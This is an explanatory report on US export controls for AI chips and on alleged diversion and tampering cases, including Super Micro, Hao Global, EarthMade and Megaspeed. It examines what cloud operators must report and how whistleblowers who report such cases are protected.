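# Reporting the diversion of or tampering with AI chips: the duties of cloud operators and the protection of whistleblowers

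## Chips, cloud operators and what counts as a report

Advanced AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The United States has restricted their export since 2022, mainly to keep them out of Chinese military and surveillance programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods with civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the EAR.

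Many of these chips are far from the United States, in data centres run by AI cloud operators, companies that rent out the chips' computing power. An operator's staff would be among the first to notice that a server had disappeared, that someone had changed its serial number, or that a customer was not the company it claimed to be. What must the operator then report, to whom and how fast? If the operator does not report it, where can an employee take the information without losing her job?

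Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user, or putting it to a use, that the law or the licence does not allow. Tampering means altering a chip, its server, its identity marks or its security functions so that nobody can verify the chip's location, identity or use.

### Which chips the rules cover

BIS sorts goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Chips powerful enough to matter for AI fall under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under ECCN 4A090, so a buyer cannot escape the control by ordering the chip inside a server. The main test is a number called total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

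TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step (D = A × B + C) contains one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is handling, and the total covers all the processing units on the chip. Manufacturers' data sheets usually already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length.

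A chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance is high enough relative to its area. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. That gives each H100 a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and a server with eight of them a total of about 126,000.

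Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's classification, destination, user and use. The EAR govern exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so the controls still apply after a chip's first sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the licence requirement also applies to deliveries outside China if the recipient's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

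US export controls still allow some AI chip sales to China. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began reviewing exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case. By December 2026 US chipmakers had won approval to sell about 880,000 such chips to Chinese buyers, according to congressional records cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. But the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept its presumption of denial for reexports, so sending a server from a Malaysian data centre to Shenzhen without a licence is illegal, even if the same model could have gone there legally from California.

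### From the designer to the renting customer

Many parties handle a chip before anyone computes with it, and each sees a different part of its history. One company can fill several roles.

| Party | What it does | What it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Designs the chip, has a foundry make it, sells it on | Orders too large for the buyer; the results of its own site visits |
| Server maker | Builds chips into servers and gives them serial numbers | Delivery addresses; repair requests from unexpected places |
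| Reseller | Sells servers to data centres | A buyer with no plausible use for them |
| Freight forwarder | Moves the goods | New labels, odd routes, false descriptions |
| Bank | Moves the money | Payments from a firm that appears nowhere on the shipping papers |
| Data centre owner | Supplies building, power and cooling | Equipment leaving; power use that does not fit the claimed hardware |
| AI cloud operator | Runs the servers and rents them out | Inventory, access logs, customer records |
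| Renting customer | Computes remotely | Who really uses the rented capacity |

Several of these signs come from *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a guide to recent enforcement by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Under the EAR, such a sign is a red flag, a warning that a company must resolve before a transaction goes ahead. BIS has named as one red flag a site without the power, cooling or floor space for the chips it has supposedly bought. Only someone close to the building can check this.

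After delivery, the operator can see the most, because it sees both the hardware and the people using it. Companies further up the chain depend on what the operator tells them or lets them inspect. Nvidia visits customers' sites, and according to The Korea Times it announced at the end of November 2026 that it would also require some AI data centres abroad to run a tool that verifies where their chips are. But inspections tend to follow large orders. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, includes an alleged smuggling case in which a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Removing a dozen servers from a site a year after delivery would not trigger such a visit.

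### Diversion, tampering and forbidden remote use

Physical diversion, in which a chip is sent somewhere it is not allowed to go, is the simplest case. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who allegedly used a California company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. It sold to firms with no apparent means of using them, and it failed a BIS check in Singapore.

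Tampering is often meant to hide a diversion, but it leaves different traces. In the case prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, announced in December 2025, workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels with those of an invented brand, and the shipping papers described the goods as "adapters". Gregory Allen described a subtler method in written testimony to the science committee of the House of Representatives, citing an investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet. He said smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already gone and stuck them on other machines. An inspector who only counted boxes and read labels would not detect the substitution.

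Remote use means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that such rental fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that give companies with Chinese parents more than 12 million TPP, a threshold set out in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rental below that amount can remain lawful. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times.

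A technician who inspects the hardware can find a missing server and perhaps a doctored label, but not forbidden remote use. The evidence for that is in contracts, ownership records and login data, which sales and compliance staff handle.

### How much smuggling there is

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (a 90 percent interval), with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second, so a newer chip can count as more than one. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes capacity rented outside the country.

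The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted down for allegations that may be false or chips that never arrived, and up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second starts with the grey market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each handles, with an allowance for chips that bypass sellers. This gave 700,000. Epoch AI ran both as simulations that repeatedly draw each uncertain input at random, and combined the results with more weight on the allegations.

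This estimate is uncertain. About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two unproven cases, the Super Micro indictment (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the investigation of the operator Megaspeed (111,000), although Epoch AI discounted both. The calculation is also very sensitive to the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25 percent, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10 to 80 percent in the main text but only to 60 percent in a footnote. The market-side calculation is not fully independent of earlier work, because it borrows its structure from the think tank CNAS (2025), which had counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and called its own stock data patchy and probably unreliable.

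Trade statistics offer a separate check. In September 2026, an entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Customs offices can disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit, but a gap of that size is consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. The exact number of smuggled chips is unknown, but it seems likely to be in the hundreds of thousands. If Epoch AI's central assumption is roughly right, most of them moved without the authorities hearing of it.

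### Four kinds of report

The word "report" covers several acts with quite different legal consequences.

A mandatory report is one that a statute, regulation or licence condition requires a company to make. Many such reports are routine. Under the January 2026 policy, for instance, a company that wants to ship chips to China must give BIS a list of remote users in China and certain other countries. Most of the current legislative argument is about a different kind of mandatory report, the kind a company would have to make when a chip goes missing.

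A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report to BIS of its own possible violation, made in return for lighter treatment. The company usually decides whether to make one after a lawyer has estimated the likely penalty.

An internal report goes from an employee to a manager, a compliance officer or a company hotline. No authority learns of it unless the company passes it on. It can still change the company's legal position, because a manager who has heard about missing servers will find it harder to later claim not to have known. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from warning signs that a company ignored.

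An employee can also report directly to an authority, in the United States or in the country where the data centre stands. Morrison Foerster lists whistleblower reports among the ordinary ways export investigations begin. An employee's willingness to risk reporting depends largely on having a protected channel. This is a route for reports that the law shields through confidentiality, a ban on retaliation, or both. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits and any other harm inflicted on someone for reporting.

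A company's duty to report and a channel for insiders make up for each other's weaknesses. The company has the purchase records, the customer contracts and access to every room, and a duty to report gives it a reason to count its servers regularly. But the duty works only on companies that mean to comply. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people who had allegedly bought chips for China through Janford Realtor, a Florida front company with no legitimate role in the chip industry. A reporting duty would not have led Janford to report anything. Operators that aren't smugglers but would rather not know about diversion are probably more common. If the duty begins only when the company has knowledge, the easiest way to avoid it is not to count the servers. The law can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but somebody has to prove the blindness first.

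An employee can supply that proof, but she has only some of the facts. A technician may know that a rack is empty without knowing whether head office sold the servers lawfully, and she risks her livelihood if she reports on a guess. A clear reporting duty on the company also helps her. If the law requires the company to report a missing server to an authority within a set number of days, she can report its failure to do so without having to show where the server went.

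### The Johor test case

The following example is invented. It serves as a common yardstick for the rules and bills.

An AI cloud operator in Johor runs 2,000 H100 chips in 250 servers of eight chips each. It bought them in 2025, when the purchase needed no US licence in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had written a worldwide licence requirement into ECCN 3A090 early that year, but never enforced it and formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A Chinese-owned company would have needed a licence even then, but this operator has no Chinese parent. It therefore holds no US licence for these servers and has no licence conditions to meet.

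One of its customers does have a Chinese parent and rents 800 of the chips. At 15,800 TPP each, they total about 12.6 million TPP, slightly above the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

During a stock-take, staff find that 12 servers, containing 96 chips, are missing. Three of the remaining servers have altered serial labels. The missing chips are a tiny fraction of Epoch AI's total, but investigators pursue even smaller quantities. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) traced at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, to Chinese universities and research institutes. Nobody in Johor knows where the 12 servers went. They may be in China, in another of the company's buildings, or at a repair shop that never returned them. The altered labels make the innocent explanations less likely but don't rule them out, and nothing so far connects the customer with the Chinese parent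 to the missing servers.

A technician notices the gap and the labels. She tells her manager, who tells her to drop it.

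## The Super Micro indictment over servers sent to China

The largest smuggling allegation in Epoch AI's count also centres on altered serial labels like those in the Johor example. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three conspired to send servers with restricted chips to customers in China without a licence.

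Super Micro is not a defendant. The company says the three men deceived it, and that what they allegedly did broke its own rules.

### The charges and where they stand

The March indictment has three counts: conspiring to violate ECRA, which carries up to 20 years in prison, conspiring to smuggle goods out of the United States, and conspiring to defraud the government. Sun at first pleaded not guilty. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to those three counts and a fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

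Liaw has pleaded not guilty and still denied the charges on 10 October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case and was still not in custody in May 2026.

Sun's plea establishes his own guilt. A conspiracy requires at least two people, so he also in effect admitted that someone else took part. But a court can't treat one defendant's plea as proof against another. Prosecutors still have to prove what Liaw and Chang did and knew, and the indictment's account of them remains an allegation.

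### The alleged route through Thailand

Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian firm ("Company-1" in the indictment) to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1, and a logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents presented Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro would approve the sales.

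In May 2026 Hawkins and Lindberg reported in Bloomberg's *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* that Company-1 was OBON Corp of Bangkok and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several final customers. They cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Alibaba denied any involvement, and the reporters could not reach OBON. The US authorities had not publicly accused either company at that point. Reuters said in *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

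The $2.5 billion in the headlines is roughly what Company-1 paid Super Micro for servers in 2024 and 2025. In its announcement, the Justice Department gave a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it was at least about $510 million. Some of the remaining servers may have stayed in Thailand. OBON had helped create Siam AI, a Thai cloud operator, and a person familiar with Siam AI's business told Hawkins and Lindberg that OBON was one of Siam AI's suppliers. Siam AI's chief executive, who had earlier run OBON, said his company had no part in any smuggling.

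Sales to Company-1 rose to nearly $100 million in the quarter to June 2024, which led Super Micro's compliance staff to audit the customer and pause shipments that October. Sales recovered in 2025 and jumped in April and May, shortly before Thailand was due to come under the worldwide licence requirement that BIS never enforced. The compliance team stopped shipments again in April but soon released them. Over the two years, one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned came from Company-1, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

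Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. These details come from an account of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

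### What the inspections missed

Super Micro's compliance team ordered another review in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, and the defendants had filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working copies of Super Micro's machines. Sun sent photos and videos of the copies to one of the auditors. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, this auditor was elsewhere at the time, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

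Several days later BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in effect in March 2026. A Commerce Department officer inspected the stored servers in December 2025, about four months after the request. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for the visit by putting labels and serial number stickers from the real product on some of the same dummies. Sun then allegedly lied to the officer. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations, so anyone with access to the footage could have known more than the officer did.

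This is tampering with a server's identity, though it didn't require altering a chip. As with the copied serial numbers that Allen described, the labels can match the delivery list while every real server is in another country.

A running server is harder to fake than one in storage, because it has to do some computing and its electronics can identify it without a sticker. This is part of the case for the location checks now before Congress. The technician in the Johor example works with live equipment and would probably spot a dummy within minutes, because it would never appear on the network. The auditors and the officer, however, were looking at goods in storage. Storing so many AI servers was itself suspicious, since they bring in no revenue while boxed and lose value when newer chips appear.

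### Who could have noticed, and who had to report

Under US export law, the companies involved had no general duty to report a suspected diversion to BIS. The EAR do forbid a company to sell, transport, finance or service goods when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A company that learned of the diversion therefore had to stop dealing with the goods, but it could choose whether to make a voluntary self-disclosure.

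| Party | What it could have seen, if the allegations are true | Duty to report a suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's compliance team | One customer's orders growing very fast; leases that a call to the landlord might have exposed | No general duty; could tell BIS |
| Nvidia | Far more servers than the buyer could house | No general duty; could tell BIS |
| Logistics company | An order to repack expensive servers in unmarked boxes | No general duty; could tell BIS |
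| Workers at the storage sites | Thousands of machines that did not work | None; could tell an authority |
| Banks in New York | Very large payments from a little-known company | Yes, to the US Treasury |

Banks are the exception because US law requires them to file suspicious activity reports. The law also keeps those reports secret, so the public can't know whether a bank filed one here. A bank might easily have seen nothing wrong, because it would have seen a company that claimed to be buying servers paying a company that sells them.

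It is also unclear whether an insider made a report. BIS asked for its hold within days of the August audit, which would fit equally well with a tip from an auditor, a disclosure by Super Micro, or an investigation already under way. Neither the Justice Department in its announcement nor Hawkins and Lindberg in their report named a source.

What the compliance team did internally is better documented. The team stopped shipments twice and audited the customer more than once. If the indictment is right, those efforts failed partly because a board member was working against them. An employee who thought the company had lifted a hold for bad reasons would have needed a way to report it to the independent directors or to an authority without going through him. The company announced an inquiry by its independent directors only after the arrests.

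A duty on Company-1 to report missing servers would have achieved little, since its executives allegedly took part in the scheme. A duty on Super Micro might have made more difference, because its compliance team first paused shipments in October 2024, ten months before BIS requested its hold and half a year before the $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. But the team seems to have had only a suspicion about a fast-growing customer at that point, so a law that covered only known diversion might not have required a report.

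### Nvidia's answer about OBON's capacity

Officials think Nvidia, too, should have noticed. OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data centre space for the servers it bought, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation of October 2026. Thailand's operating AI data centres total only a few hundred megawatts. When OBON announced its plans in 2024, it spoke of putting Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok.

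A rough calculation supports the officials' figure. Prosecutors in another case put the price of 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or some $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy almost 9,000 servers. Each draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, so together they would need nearly 90 megawatts, not counting cooling. OBON also bought newer models, which cost more and use more power, but the total power would be of a similar order of magnitude.

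Nvidia rejected the criticism. A spokesperson called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and added that servers can help a startup raise money and secure data centre space. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

Nvidia's reply has some merit, because a young company may well order servers before it has a building for them. But BIS lists a site too small for its chips as a red flag. A growth plan could resolve that red flag if somebody had checked the lease with the landlord and the power supply with the utility. The alleged false leases suggest that the people behind the orders expected questions about the site.

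Nvidia has since begun making such checks itself. By July 2026 its staff were visiting Asian customers' data centres, verifying contracts and interviewing end users, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Soha's Vietnamese report *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*. More than half of its earlier Asian customers had lost their place on the list of approved buyers, though they could fix the problems and reapply. In late November Nvidia told Super Micro and its competitor Dell to suspend server deliveries to Thailand and other countries in the region, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

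Sellers have sometimes helped to stop a diversion even when they had no duty to report it. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Nvidia says its checks have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, apparently referring to this case.

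### Hao Global and EarthMade

Hao Global, a shell company in Houston, is part of the Operation Gatekeeper case, in which warehouse workers allegedly put an invented brand on Nvidia's products. The Wire China reported that its owner, a Texas businessman named Hsu, used it to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Investigators say the scheme began in October 2024 and lasted eight months. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025.

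The stickers on the Super Micro dummies were meant to hide the absence of the real servers, while the invented brand in the Hao Global case was meant to pass restricted chips off as ordinary goods as they left the country. An audit of the buyer's data centre might expose the dummies, but only a freight forwarder, a customs officer or a warehouse worker had much chance of noticing the false brand. Hao Global's chips left directly from the United States, so no foreign cloud operator was in a position to report them.

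The guilty pleas establish that Hsu and his company committed the export offences they admitted. The relabelling allegations also concern other people, and they remain unproven against anyone who has not been convicted.

The third case is at an earlier stage. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian company called EarthMade Computer, on charges of conspiring to violate the export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. According to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he allegedly got more than $300 million worth of servers to China by sending them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false paperwork that named permissible users and destinations. An FBI official said the buyer was the Chinese government. At the time of the arrest, no court had tested the grand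 jury's accusations.

The payments in this case would have been a stronger warning than those in the Super Micro case. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally charge for moving servers and have little reason to pay for them. EarthMade's bank and any bookkeeper at the company could have seen who was paying. The bank had a legal duty to report a suspicious payment, but a bookkeeper would have had to decide whether to tell anyone.

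## Megaspeed, a cloud operator under investigation

Megaspeed International of Singapore is an AI cloud operator with real customers, whereas Company-1 in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as the user of servers it was passing on. Megaspeed has affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand, and investigators in the United States and Singapore are examining whether it also diverted chips. It denies any wrongdoing, and neither country had announced charges against it by early December 2026.

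### How the investigations developed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. By November 2025, it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg figures cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. At the H100 server price used above for OBON, that would buy about 16,000 servers with some 130,000 chips. Newer models cost more, so the real number is probably lower.

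The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and questioned its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. The two departments gave this chronology in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) posted on 17 November 2026. They named no charges, chips or regulations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

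Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were also investigating Megaspeed, for suspected breaches of domestic law, Cherney reported for Reuters. They suspect the company of making false declarations about server purchases, and they want to know whether servers shipped to Malaysia went on to another country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce American export controls and that Megaspeed's chips had never physically entered Singapore, The Korea Times reported. Singapore could therefore question the executives, but the hardware was in other countries. The authorities did not find enough evidence to charge Alice Huang, so they let her go and barred her from returning. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan commentary, cites two unnamed sources who claimed that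 Washington gave Singapore little help in tracing the shipments.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of illegal transfers. On 15 November 2026 it told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

On 23 November 2026 BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive goods covered by the EAR. BIS will by default refuse licences to supply these companies. It cited a "significant risk" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026) that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that diversion had occurred.

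### Moving chips and renting them out

Press reports often conflate two allegations. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly re-exported them to China or made them available to Chinese companies, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Re-exporting the processors to China without a licence would be illegal, but making them available to Chinese companies might have been ordinary business.

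The most concrete report of physical diversion came in November 2026, when Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. This is good evidence that somebody diverted the servers, but weaker evidence against Megaspeed, because Gigabyte did not name the customer.

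The rental business is better documented. Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remained its largest customer, according to a Financial Times report relayed in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. But such rentals generally needed no US licence before the November 2026 rule on remote access. Megaspeed could therefore have rented Alibaba far more than that rule's threshold of roughly 760 H100 chips in 2025 without breaking US export law.

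If Megaspeed's ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, the 2023 rule would have required a licence for the original deliveries, even if no chip ever left Malaysia. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was fully owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. That is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, relayed in UA.News' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, which described Alice Huang as a Chinese businesswoman and the controlling shareholder. However, the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is based, not on a shareholder's nationality.

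An employee thinking of reporting Megaspeed in 2025 would have needed to distinguish between missing servers, which could indicate a crime, and a large contract with Alibaba, which on its own would not.

### What the inspections could show

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told Bloomberg in November 2025 that his company had found no diversion of its chips to China. The next month, Nvidia said its review of Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion. But by then Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for months. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia staff had visited a Megaspeed data centre and that some employees there did not want them to examine the systems. He said this resistance had led Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter,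 to put Megaspeed on the list. The Commerce Department's request for sales records a month earlier may also have contributed.

A supplier's failure to find diversion means much less if the customer blocked some inspections. Nvidia could honestly say it had no proof, but it had not been able to look everywhere. It stopped selling because of the refusal but, like the sellers in the Super Micro case, had no general duty to tell BIS why.

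The government inspection in June 2025 also left many questions unanswered, and the departments did not publish what the agents found. Even a perfect count shows only which servers were at one site on one day, and Megaspeed's purchases were large enough to fill several sites. To rule out diversion, inspectors would have needed to match serial numbers against sales records at every site at about the same time, and check that the machines worked. A company that expects an inspection can also prepare for it. In Operation Gatekeeper, one defendant allegedly helped organise sham inspections, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that in other cases smugglers removed the processors from servers after an inspection.

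US officials also compared the volume of chips Megaspeed had imported with the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed, and the figures did not match. Officials can make this comparison without access to the buildings, so the operator can't stage it. But the mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as chips in storage or at undisclosed sites. Someone who worked at Megaspeed could have told investigators whether it did.

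### Where the first information came from

It isn't publicly known whether an insider helped start the case. The two departments credited "proactive monitoring" by Commerce, which could mean anything from trade statistics to intelligence, and mentioned no informant. Agencies often keep informants secret, so the omission doesn't rule out a tip from an employee or a rival.

The New York Times made the case public in an investigation published in October 2025, at least nine months after the Commerce Department had begun its own. According to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025), the newspaper's sources were more than six current and former officials and people familiar with the companies, all speaking anonymously. Days later, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary to request an investigation and acknowledged that he was relying on the newspaper's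 report (Cotton, 2025).

In a separate Singaporean case, a minister said in March 2025 that the authorities had begun investigating suspected fraud in sales of Nvidia servers after an anonymous tip-off, without any request from another country (Fortune, 2025).

The US government had information about Megaspeed well before it restricted the company. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. A spokesman also said that Nvidia had cut off new shipments in June 2025 and that the ban was still in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol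 Hill*. It is unclear how to reconcile these statements, or whether the ban covered subsidiaries and purchases through third parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that the decision belonged to Commerce.

A duty to report suspicions might therefore have made little difference by the middle of 2025, because BIS was already suspicious. Specific evidence, such as the serial numbers of missing servers or the name of the company that collected them, could have made more difference. Megaspeed's employees were in the best position to supply it.

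### Conflicts of interest at the top

Jensen Huang testified that he had an affair with Alice Huang from late 2024 until early 2026, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. For much of that time she ran a large Nvidia customer that the US government was investigating. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he told senators he had heard about government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". He also acknowledged that he did not tell Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

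In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Teter's decision to put Megaspeed on the no-sell list suggests that Nvidia's compliance system could still act against it during the relationship. But after Teter testified in private on 2 December, lawmakers told reporters that he had contradicted Huang and that they doubted the rigour of Nvidia's controls, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

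An undisclosed conflict of interest can stop people from reporting even if the executive never interferes. Suppose an Nvidia engineer had come back from a Megaspeed site in 2025 convinced that servers were missing. She might have sent her concern up a chain that ended with Huang because she did not know about the relationship, or kept quiet to protect her career because she had heard rumours of it. Teter was a reasonable person to tell, since he acted on the blocked inspections. She could also have gone to the independent directors, though they did not know about the conflict, or directly to BIS or the Justice Department.

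Even reporting to the government might have worried her. The New York Times reported that Commerce stopped its investigation after Teter contacted the agents running it. TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports* repeated the claim without verifying it. Commerce officials denied that senior staff had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. In their joint statement, the departments said the transfer to Justice followed the June inspection. Whichever account is right, someone reporting on a powerful company would want to know that its lawyers could not learn her identity.

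A Megaspeed employee had fewer options. If Alice Huang was both chief executive and controlling shareholder until August 2025, nobody inside the company could reliably overrule her. An internal hotline would have helped an employee report a dishonest warehouse manager, but not the owner. The same would be true in the Johor example if the owner had ordered the manager to tell the technician to drop the matter. Even if the law required a report, the owner could claim that the 12 servers had gone for repair. The technician would need to report directly to an authority, and the authority would need a way to check the company's story.

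### Nvidia's new checks and compliance officers

On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, Nvidia promised to require specialist AI cloud operators outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, the location tool mentioned earlier. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 chips. The company will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

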